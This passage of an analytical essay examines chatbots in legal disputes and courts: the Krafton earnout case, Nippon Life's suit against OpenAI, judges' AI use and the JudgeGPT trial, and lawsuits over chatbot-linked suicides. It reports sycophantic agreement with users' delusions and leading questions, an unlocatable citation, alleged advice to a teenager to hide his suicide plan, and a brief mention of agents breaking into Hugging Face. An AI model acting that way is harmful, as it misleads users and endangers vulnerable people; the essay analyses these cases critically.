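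He kept asking after hearing the same discouraging answer twice. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he then asked what to do if there was no deal, ChatGPT drew up a plan that included telling fans the dispute was about quality, locking down the studio's access to the online store Steam, and preparing material for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month, and it fired all three leaders on 1 July.

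Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She gave Gill his job back, with control over the release, and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence, 258 days according to Troutman's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026). She left the question of money for a second phase, but the parties settled instead. Krafton announced the settlement on 1 July 2026 without giving its terms, according to Korean journalist 문's *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (2026). Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, reports that Gill stepped down again and that the game's developers will receive much larger bonuses.

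The ruling on the breach does not show that Kim would have behaved differently without ChatGPT. He wanted to avoid the payment before he opened the chat, and a human colleague told him in late June that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Krafton's lawyers also wrote one of the letters that the plan called for. ChatGPT clearly contributed a detailed strategy. Its answer to Kim's question about cancelling the earnout was sound, but he got a more useful reply when he asked how to win instead of whether he could. A sycophancy test that covered only the first answer would have found nothing wrong.

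The chats also became evidence against the company. Kim admitted deleting some of them, including the one with the discouraging answer, but he had described that answer in a message to Park and sent the later plan to another colleague. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's own prompts may not have the legal protection that covers advice from a lawyer. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger of the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the chats the most prominence. They were vivid evidence of motive, but Krafton also changed its reasons for firing the three. It first said that they wanted to release the game too early, then dropped that reason during the lawsuit and offered new ones, which Will found to be pretexts.

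### Trying to reopen a settlement

Graciela Dela Torre fired her lawyer after consulting ChatGPT, according to Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which she had sued after it stopped paying her disability benefits. They settled in January 2024, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring the same claim again. A year later she asked the court to reopen it. In February 2025 the judge refused, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

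That much is in the court's records. In March 2026 Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's role, and no court has ruled on its allegations. The complaint alleges that Dela Torre's lawyer told her the case could not be reopened, and that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly concluded that he was. Nippon Life claims she then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write the motion to reopen the case and dozens of later filings, including a second lawsuit that repeated the settled claims. One filing cited a decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that Nippon Life could not find at the place cited. When someone asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it gave the same citation and a summary.

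Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*. The company accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and interfering with the settlement. To prove interference under Illinois law, Nippon Life has to show that a valid contract existed, that OpenAI knew about it, that OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, that she broke it as a result, and that Nippon Life suffered a loss.

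Knowledge and intent are the hardest of these to prove. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in May to end the case, arguing that responsibility lies with the people who misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent the law requires. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's reply. Nippon Life says the relevant intent is OpenAI's, shown in how it trained the model, and alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. The insurer also draws on product liability, the law at issue in some lawsuits over users' deaths, to argue that a company is responsible for its tools. Finally, it points out that OpenAI itself described the agents that broke into Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on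 a goal, which suggests they do more than predict words.

Causation may also be a problem. By Nippon Life's own account, Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, four days before the reply she took to ChatGPT. The idea therefore did not come from the chatbot, though it may have made her more determined and probably made the filings much easier to produce.

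The claim about practising law depends less on anyone's state of mind. Kalish thinks it would be an open-and-shut case if a friend without a licence had given the same help. However, Nippon Life relied on a nineteenth-century Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals instead of the one Kalish considers the obvious fit, a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending in October 2026.

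Kalish also accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice" while denying that it can know or intend anything. Those positions are compatible, since a legal handbook can help people without knowing or intending anything. But a handbook can't read a letter from a woman's lawyer and tell her that he is manipulating her, as Nippon Life says ChatGPT did.

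## Using a chatbot to prepare or decide a court case

In the Krafton and Nippon Life cases, one side used a chatbot and a judge then looked at the result. Judges now use chatbots themselves. Like any other user, a judge may be the only person who checks the chatbot's answer, but the ruling also binds people who did not choose to consult a chatbot.

### From a timeline to a ruling

How much a chatbot's error matters depends on what the judge asked it to do. The tasks below are ordered roughly from least to most influence on a case.

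| Task | What the tool does | What an error could change | How a judge can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronology | Puts the events in the filings in order | Whether a claim came too late, or who knew what first | Compare each entry with the document behind it |
| Legal research | Finds statutes and earlier cases | Which rule the judge applies | Open every case, and search separately for missing ones |
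| Summary | Shortens filings, exhibits or testimony | Which evidence the judge ever sees | Read the originals |
| Draft | Writes up a decision the judge has already made | What the ruling orders, and how later courts read it | Edit it line by line against the record |
| Reasons | Supplies the argument for a result | Whether the result follows from the law | Work through the argument without the tool |
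| Outcome | Proposes who should win | Who wins | Decide the case before looking |

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to prepare cases and draft rulings, according to *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026). He uploads the filings and immediately gets a timeline that would take a clerk 30 minutes to an hour to make. In an age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask for any statements that seem discriminatory. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes decides the case and then has AI draft the ruling.

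Invented material is the easiest error to catch, because the judge can look for the source and fail to find it. One federal judge had heard of a tool that made up a witness when summarising a transcript. Omissions are much harder to catch. If a tool misses one damaging remark in 2,000 pages of testimony, no link in its output will lead the judge to that remark. Reading a random tenth of the pages would give the judge only a one in ten chance of finding it, and reading all of them would use up the time the tool saved.

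Legal research tools usually link to the cases they cite, which helps a judge confirm that a case exists and supports the point. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which two leading legal tools made mistakes in 17–33% of queries, though their makers say they have improved since. Links don't show whether the sources were selected fairly. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, gives an example in Butler (2026), *Reimagining justice*. Large law firms, which tend to defend employers, publish more articles than their opponents, so a question about employment discrimination may produce an answer that slightly favours the employer. She therefore asks the tool for contrary views.

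In *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, Mawson (2026) reports that a judge in South Africa had ChatGPT reconcile a set of car payments. This is a clerical task, but it largely determines the outcome if the dispute is about how much someone owes.

### How many judges use AI

The best evidence on how judges use AI comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in the courts they studied. Of the 112 who replied, 69 (about 62%) had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so daily or weekly. Among the 110 who answered the question about tasks, 30% used AI for legal research, the most common use, and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Five used it to inform decisions and two to make them.

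Only 22.3% of the sampled judges replied, so the replies may be unrepresentative even though the sample was random. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply uses AI, the true share in the sample is 69 ÷ 502, or about 14%. If they all do, it is about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey's margin of error of nine percentage points doesn't account for nonresponse. Judges who are enthusiastic about AI may have been keener to reply, though some who rely on it heavily may have preferred not to disclose that.

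The answers are also a little inconsistent, as fifteen judges who had reported using an AI tool later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Judges may also not know whether their staff use AI. About 40% reported that others in their chambers use it for legal research, but some said they didn't know. One judge who doesn't use AI receives findings from a spouse who does. A fifth of the judges formally ban their staff from using AI, and about a quarter have no official policy.

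### The JudgeGPT trial

Surveys can't show how AI affects a court's work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash ran a much more ambitious study with Pakistan's judiciary, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026). They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the program searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes by keyword, adds the ten best-matching passages to the question, and writes an answer that cites them in footnotes.

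The 1,559 judges who took part make up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT, with training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT, with a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

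The targeted training was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. The gap in use between the first two groups is strong evidence that access alone doesn't lead judges to use such a tool much.

In a district where the median share of judges (about 20%) had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year than they would have if no judges had received them. This is 6.3% of the roughly 29,200 cases the average district resolves annually. Judges did not report working longer hours.

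Court records cover whole districts, so the researchers got this result by comparing changes in districts with many early users and districts with few, not by comparing the three groups. They adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for changes that affected all of them. They can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, because the early users received both.

The size of the effect is also surprising. If the other 80% of judges worked as before and everyone had a similar caseload, the early users must have resolved

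6.3% ÷ 20% ≈ 32% more cases each.

Yet the average judge with targeted training sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week. Perhaps those prompts sped up a step that was seriously delaying cases, or colleagues picked up useful habits, but something else may also have changed in those districts. The trial makes it likely that JudgeGPT with training helped courts resolve more cases, but the court data cover only one year after the launch, and another year could change the 6.3% estimate considerably.

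Chat logs show that, compared with the general course, targeted training shifted judges' use of the chatbot from open-ended legal questions towards bounded tasks, such as improving or summarising a text. Open-ended questions are more likely to produce invented answers, and judges need longer to check the answers. Judges sought information or explanation in nearly 60% of prompts. In about a fifth, they had already decided what the text should conclude. In another fifth, they asked the tool to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an order without much input of their own. In a survey, very few American federal judges reported using AI to make decisions. Pakistani trial judges may simply work differently, but judges can also misreport their use of AI more easily in a survey than in chat logs.

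### Why appeals and writing scores say little about accuracy

More rulings are an improvement only if they are still right. Mehmood and colleagues report two reassuring measures of quality. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell very slightly as exposure rose, though the fall was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. A GPT model also compared each judge's rulings from before and after the trial, and rated the later ones better 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group.

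Appeals are a weak measure of a ruling's accuracy because the loser decides whether to appeal. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may accept a wrong ruling, and a rich company may appeal against a correct one. Suppose a tool adds ten wrong rulings to every thousand, and one in ten of the people who wrongly lose appeals. There would be only one more appeal per thousand rulings, which would be easy to miss. A well-written ruling may also discourage an appeal that should have gone ahead. How often higher courts overturn the rulings is a better measure, but in Pakistan that will take years to find out.

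The writing scores measure clarity, the presentation of facts and the quality of the legal reasoning. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's preferences about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%), so the scores reflect something lawyers value. But a ruling can present its facts clearly and still leave out the testimony that should have decided the case, and only someone who reads the case file can detect that. The judges also supplied the rulings themselves, through the course.

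A better test would give experienced judges the full files of a random sample of cases, without telling them who had used AI, and ask them to decide each case afresh. This would be expensive, and the judges would sometimes disagree, but it would measure whether the original rulings were right.

### Putting a model in the judge's place

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing a case in which they control the law and the facts. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students, an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant was remorseful in some versions and contemptuous of the tribunal in others, although this had no legal bearing on the appeal. The versions also differed in whether an earlier decision, which judges would normally respect but could depart from, favoured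 upholding or reversing the conviction.

The approximate shares who upheld the conviction were:

| | Precedent favours upholding | Precedent favours reversing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Students | 92% | 60% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% |

GPT-4o and the students tended to follow precedent, while the judges, if anything, tended to go against it. Sympathy for the defendant did influence the judges. When precedent favoured upholding the conviction, they upheld it every time for the unsympathetic defendant and 40% of the time for the sympathetic one. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, even when Posner and Saran told it that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too.

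Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version of the case, so the exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents because it couldn't process the full text. It also upheld most convictions even when precedent favored overturning them, so it followed precedent less closely than the students did.

The later study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case and a newer model, GPT-5. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident was entitled to $750,000 for pain and similar harm under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied three things:

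- The court was in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.
- The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic character.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges who had faced the same case did so 52% of the time. Sympathy made no clear difference to GPT-5 or the judges. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since 31% of them applied it when 46% should have under the law.

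The judges probably did better than the 52% suggests. Posner and Saran counted the state where both people lived as the only correct answer in South Dakota, but they doubt this is right, because the standard gives judges some discretion. In Wyoming, where the answer was clear, the judges averaged about 77% across the four versions of the case, which cuts GPT-5's lead from 48 points to about 23. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

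Results also varied between models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect record, while GPT-4.1 followed the law in only half of its runs. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, so testing it only on South Dakota cases would not have revealed any errors. This was apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived.

### Whether a judge should follow the rules so closely

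Formalists think judges should apply the law as written, and by that standard GPT-5 did what a judge is supposed to do. People can rely on a rule when they make plans only if judges follow it. If judges avoid a legislature's cap on damages because they find it unfair, unelected officials have overruled elected ones.

Legal realists hold that judges depart from rules for moral and practical reasons, and many think they sometimes should. No legislature can foresee every case, and a judge who departs from a rule to avoid an absurd result may preserve public confidence in the law. On this view, a model that always follows the rules is dangerous because it will apply even a bad rule without exception.

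Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. They argue that GPT-4o can't have been the better judge in the war crimes case, because it decided like the students, and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. But while experienced judges are surely better at running a trial or assessing a witness, students might still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact in a written appeal. It is hard to see why a defendant's good manners should affect what counts as aiding a crime. The damages cap supports the realists better, since a judge who resists it can at least give a reason.

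That suggests a practical test for judges who depart from the law, which is whether they can state their reason openly. A higher court can accept or reject a stated reason. When a judge can't state the reason, as with the sympathy that no judge mentioned, the departure looks more like bias than wisdom. A model could also flag a harsh result for a person to reconsider, without the power to change it.

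### Arbitrators that draft the award

Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further than the courts in using AI to decide cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, AAA-ICDR (2025), launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool that a major arbitration body has used to generate awards. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

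*The AI Arbitrator*, by the law firm Troutman, covers an AI-assisted arbitration process that both parties have to choose. The AI summarises their claims, and they check that the summary is accurate. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. Troutman describes this as a supervised workflow, not a robot judge.

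The best part of the design is that the parties check the summary. They know the dispute better than anyone, and they see the summary before they know who will win, so they have a strong reason to correct it. The human arbitrator's review is harder to assess because of automation bias. It would help to know how often reviewers change the winner or the sum, and how often a second arbitrator who never saw the draft would have decided differently.

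Arbitration is also a limited guide for courts because the parties consent to it. Two construction firms can decide that a faster ruling is worth the risk of a mistake, but a criminal defendant, or a mother whose insurer refuses to pay for her son's treatment, has not made any such choice.

### Colombia's T-323 and the guidance for judges

In August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed Judge Padilla's use of ChatGPT in the case of the mother in Cartagena. Its ruling, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, is one of the most important on the subject. *IA en procesos judiciales de tutela* (Lexir, 2024) explains that the court had to decide whether the judge had violated the right to due process, given the doubts about where his decision had come from.

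The court concluded that ChatGPT had not taken the judge's place, so there was no violation. It held that judges may use such tools but must make the decisions themselves, and it set out guidelines for using AI in the judiciary. It also ordered the boy's insurer not to charge the family for his care and to cover travel for him and a companion. The judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), had to circulate the decision to every court and produced a plain-language guide to it.

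The principle is sensible but hard to enforce, because only the judge knows whether the decision came before the chatbot's answer. In an interview that La Página quotes in *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico*, Padilla defended ChatGPT as a drafting aid that should not replace judges. A lower court had already reached the same result in his case. Without such an earlier ruling, a judge could follow a chatbot completely and still claim to have used it only for drafting.

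Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines on judges' use of generative AI after a newspaper found references to fake cases in a judge's decision. According to Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, do administrative work, and find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, reason about the law, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. Rodriguez's practice of having AI draft a ruling after he has decided would probably break these rules.

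A task-based rule is easier to follow than a general warning to stay in charge, but some tasks are hard to classify. Preparing a chronology involves finding information, but also choosing which events to include, and that choice reflects a view of the facts. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains that the guidelines don't show judges how to use the tools properly. The Pakistani trial supports his complaint, since training there changed what judges asked for.

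The EU regulates some uses of AI in courts by law, but most of the judiciaries described here are writing their own rules, which are at different stages. In October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales published a position statement that allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions, according to *England* in Scottish Legal News. South Africa's judges discussed a draft policy in July but had not finished it by October, partly because of concerns about data security, according to Mawson. In the United States, the federal judiciary's attempt to write court rules for AI has stalled, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, and individual judges set their own policies. Braswell, for example, removes identifying details from her prompts and forbids her clerks to let a tool make judgments for them.

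Braswell opposes making judges disclose their use of AI because she thinks a disclosure rule would discourage them from learning about AI. That worry is fair for grammar checks and timelines, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about an AI-written summary of the evidence or draft of the reasons, because a losing party who doesn't know that AI wrote the summary can't ask what it left out.

### What the parties gain and lose

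The strongest argument for using AI in the courts is that it could reduce delays. Pakistan has 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For someone who has lost their home or their wages, a slow ruling can be as bad as a wrong one. AI can also help people understand their case. When someone appears without a lawyer, Braswell uses it to turn legal jargon into plain language before she explains a point from the bench.

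Consistency is another real benefit, since two people with the same case should get the same result. But if every judge uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose that each of three judges on a panel has a 20% chance of getting a case wrong, and that they decide independently. The majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%.

If all three judges on a panel always follow the same model, and it is wrong 20% of the time, the panel is wrong 20% of the time. The judges no longer correct each other's mistakes, and an appeal court that uses the same model may miss them too. A much more accurate model could still be worth the loss of independent judgment, but a court would need to know the model's error rate on the kind of case it is deciding.

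AI could reduce some biases and add others. Mehmood and colleagues found no clear change in how judges wrote about women or religion, but this doesn't rule out bias in who won. A chatbot's sycophancy may be a bigger problem for judges than its prejudice. A judge who asks a leading question may get agreement, as Padilla did. Asking for the best argument on each side, in separate conversations, would at least make the chatbot argue against the judge's first impression.

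Human judges don't always give their real reasons either, as defenders of AI rightly point out, but writing reasons still helps a judge check the decision. A judge who can't make the argument work may realise that the result is wrong. A chatbot can produce a fluent argument for almost any result, so a judge who lets one write the reasons loses this warning. Letting a chatbot draft the timeline of the case carries much less risk.

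Judges also need the authority to decide. Lee argues that opaque AI systems should be kept out of the independent tribunal that Canada's constitution guarantees to anyone charged with an offence. A judge's mind is opaque too, but people know who appointed the judge and can challenge a conflict of interest, while they may not know who wrote a model's instructions. JudgeGPT's system prompt was harmless and mostly told the model to cite the cases it received, but the judges who used JudgeGPT couldn't see or change the prompt. A court could deal with this by publishing the system prompt and controlling any updates to the model. Posner and Saran suggest that AI could settle small disputes under mechanical rules if human judges can review the results, which seems reasonable as long as asking for a review is cheap and easy.

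Even so, courts may not get faster. Several judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey complained that people without lawyers now use AI to produce long filings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous or wrong about the law. Some of these people have good claims that they could never have written up before, and a judge has to read every filing to find those claims. If the number of filings grows faster than the number of rulings, people will wait longer even though each judge works faster.

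## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide

To judge whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, a court has to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. Unlike the terms of a contract, the answer isn't written in any document. Suicide rarely has a single cause. Illness, loss, isolation and conflict often act together, and a chatbot may add to them, ease them or make no difference. Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line or emergency service elsewhere.

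### The evidence an investigator would need

An investigator would start with the complete conversation record, including deleted chats, the time of each message, the model version and anything the chatbot had stored about the user. Excerpts aren't enough, because they could show a few alarming replies among thousands of careful ones, or the reverse. A chatbot's behaviour can also change over a long conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages.

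The version of a chatbot matters because models have changed. The research organisation Transluce tested 77 versions of AI models, dating from May 2024 to July 2026, in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. It found that newer models respond much better when the crisis is obvious. Evidence about a model from early 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the chatbot that someone uses today.

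The investigator also needs the person's history from before the first chat, such as earlier attempts, diagnoses, bereavements and what friends noticed. If suicidal thoughts came first, the chatbot did not start them, though it may have made them worse. A sudden change after a particular reply, such as cancelling a doctor's appointment the next morning, is better evidence than a decline that coincides with heavier chatbot use, since feeling worse can itself lead someone to chat more.

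The chatbot could have given the person information they lacked, agreed that life was hopeless, or given them a reason to hide the crisis from their family. It could also have given them a reason to wait or suggested waking a parent. An investigator has to look for both harmful and helpful responses, since the same chatbot may have helped on one night and done harm on another.

The hardest thing to establish is what would probably have happened if the chatbot had not replied as it did. The answer also depends on whether the comparison is with no chatbot at all or with one that gave better replies.

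| Role of the chatbot | Compared with no chatbot | Compared with better replies |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The person would not have died | The person might also have lived |
| Worsening | The person was already in danger, and the chatbot increased it | Better replies would have avoided the increase |
| Failing to help | The danger was about the same | Better replies would have reduced the danger |
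| Merely being present | The danger was about the same | The danger was still about the same |

Showing that a chatbot worsened someone's danger does not show that it caused their death. Suppose that 1,000 people in similar crises would each have a 2% chance of dying by suicide within a year without a chatbot, and that using one raises this to 3%. Thirty of them would die instead of 20. If the chatbot saved nobody who would otherwise have died, it accounts for

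(3 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 33% of the deaths.

The chatbot has done serious harm to this group, yet each of the 30 deaths would probably have happened anyway. On the same assumption, the chatbot has to more than double the risk before any one death is more likely than not to be due to it. An investigator with a detailed transcript may be able to judge a particular death more accurately than this average allows, but only if something in the transcript distinguishes the 10 people who died because of the chatbot from the 20 who would have died anyway.

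The death of Sophie Rottenberg, aged 29, shows how hard it can be to apply these categories. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she would otherwise have told nobody, the chatbot failed to help because it did not get her to talk to someone. But if confiding in it made the secret easier to keep, it made things worse, even if its replies were kind. We can't fully determine which is true from what she typed.

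### Garcia and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that after he started using the service in April 2023, he became withdrawn, left his school's basketball team, and formed an intense romantic attachment to a chatbot playing a television character. She also alleged that the chatbot discussed suicide with him and that he was messaging it moments before he died.

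The company disputed liability, partly on free-speech grounds, which are irrelevant to whether the chatbot affected him. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has ruled on what caused his death.

The last conversation is weak evidence by itself, because a boy who messages a chatbot every day will have messaged it shortly before almost anything that happens to him. The alleged change in his behaviour over the preceding months is more informative, especially if it began soon after he joined. However, many mental health problems first appear in early adolescence, and his mother's complaint describes a diagnosis of anxiety and a mood disorder in late 2023. An investigator would want to know whether teachers or doctors had seen any signs before April. The chatbot's replies also seem to have been mixed. The New York Times, which saw some of the messages, reported in 2024 that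 the character had at one point told him not to talk about hurting himself.

### Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and this account consists of allegations from their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Later that autumn he told it that he felt lonely and anxious, and that his grandmother and dog had recently died. In December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. Over the following months ChatGPT allegedly gave him information about methods, sometimes adding crisis resources, and presented itself as understanding him better than his family did. His parents also allege that he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plan and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

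OpenAI responded in a court filing in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI also said the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company added that he had described repeatedly reaching out to people, including some he trusted. OpenAI concluded that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). No court has decided which side is right.

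Much of the complaint and much of OpenAI's answer could both be true. If Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, it did not start them. That would weaken a claim that he would have been well without ChatGPT, but would do little to rebut a claim that it made an existing danger worse. A person already at risk may also be harmed most by a bad response. OpenAI's evidence for the earlier thoughts is what Adam typed to ChatGPT, so it would be important to check it against medical records and the accounts of people who knew him.

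The message counts don't show much about ChatGPT's influence either. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. A chatbot mentions suicide when it urges someone to ring a crisis line, so a high count could reflect harmful replies or careful ones. ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals, at least one for every 13 times it mentioned suicide. But his parents allege that ChatGPT often followed a referral with the information Adam had asked for, which is very different from giving a referral alone. The flags show that OpenAI's software could recognise signs of danger, but not what effect the replies had on Adam.

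The alleged advice to keep the sign hidden is more telling than any count, because another person might have stepped in at that moment. If the surrounding messages support the parents' reading, the advice would be good evidence that ChatGPT worsened the danger, but it would not show that someone would have found the sign in time.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint used selective portions of the chats, and says that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed. Both sides have chosen what the public sees. The Decoder reports that the family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety. This accusation bears on whether the company behaved badly, but it can't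 show how much the flattery affected Adam.

### Adams and Soelberg

Police say that in August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother.

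Part of the evidence in this case was public before anyone sued, unlike in the other two. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, describe hours of videos that Soelberg posted of his chats with ChatGPT. In them, the chatbot tells him that he isn't mentally ill and that people are conspiring against him. The estate also alleges that the chatbot never suggested he see a mental health professional. OpenAI's first public statement called the deaths heartbreaking and described its work on safeguards, but did not address the merits of the allegations.

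There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the chatbot agreed with his delusions, but much weaker evidence that it led to the deaths. Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific conversations about Soelberg killing himself or his mother. Lawyers for his estate nonetheless allege that ChatGPT encouraged and convinced him to do both, according to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. The chats he did not post might support that allegation, but Adams's estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history.

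The estate itself describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o. People with psychosis have long built delusions around nearby objects such as radios and televisions, so he might have come to fear his mother without a chatbot. But a chatbot, unlike a television, can answer questions, remember a suspicion from last week and agree with it. To judge whether the agreement mattered, an investigator would check when he first suspected his mother and whether he or the chatbot raised the idea.

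The cause of each death also has to be judged separately. A belief that his mother was an enemy could help explain why Soelberg attacked her, but not why he killed himself, which he may have done because he had just attacked her. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the federal judge who let the Soelberg estate's lawsuit continue noted that the two deaths may not have had the same cause. Neither estate has yet obtained a finding on causation.

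### What OpenAI's weekly estimate can show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Platformer calculated that the first figure amounts to about 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

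OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the 0.15% figure. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports more than 900 million weekly users, which would mean about 1.35 million people if the share had stayed the same. In October 2026, OpenAI released figures on teenagers' use. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that they average under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. Neither figure measures how many teenagers talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

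A share like 0.15% helps estimate how many people need a good answer, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People bring existing troubles to a chatbot, just as callers bring them to a crisis line, and the number of calls isn't evidence that crisis lines cause suicidal thoughts. Platformer cites a figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The gap between the two percentages doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy, because the figures cover different ages, periods and kinds of thought.

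The weekly figure can't even be turned into a yearly one without knowing how often the same people appear in it. If they were the same people every week, the yearly share would be 0.15%. If they were different people every week, it would be

52 × 0.15% = 7.8%.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the true share were 0.10%, and the software caught nine in ten of these users but wrongly flagged six in every 10,000 of the others. It would flag 0.15% of all users, and 40% of those would be false alarms. The software also misses people who hide their intentions, and they may be in more danger than those who write openly.

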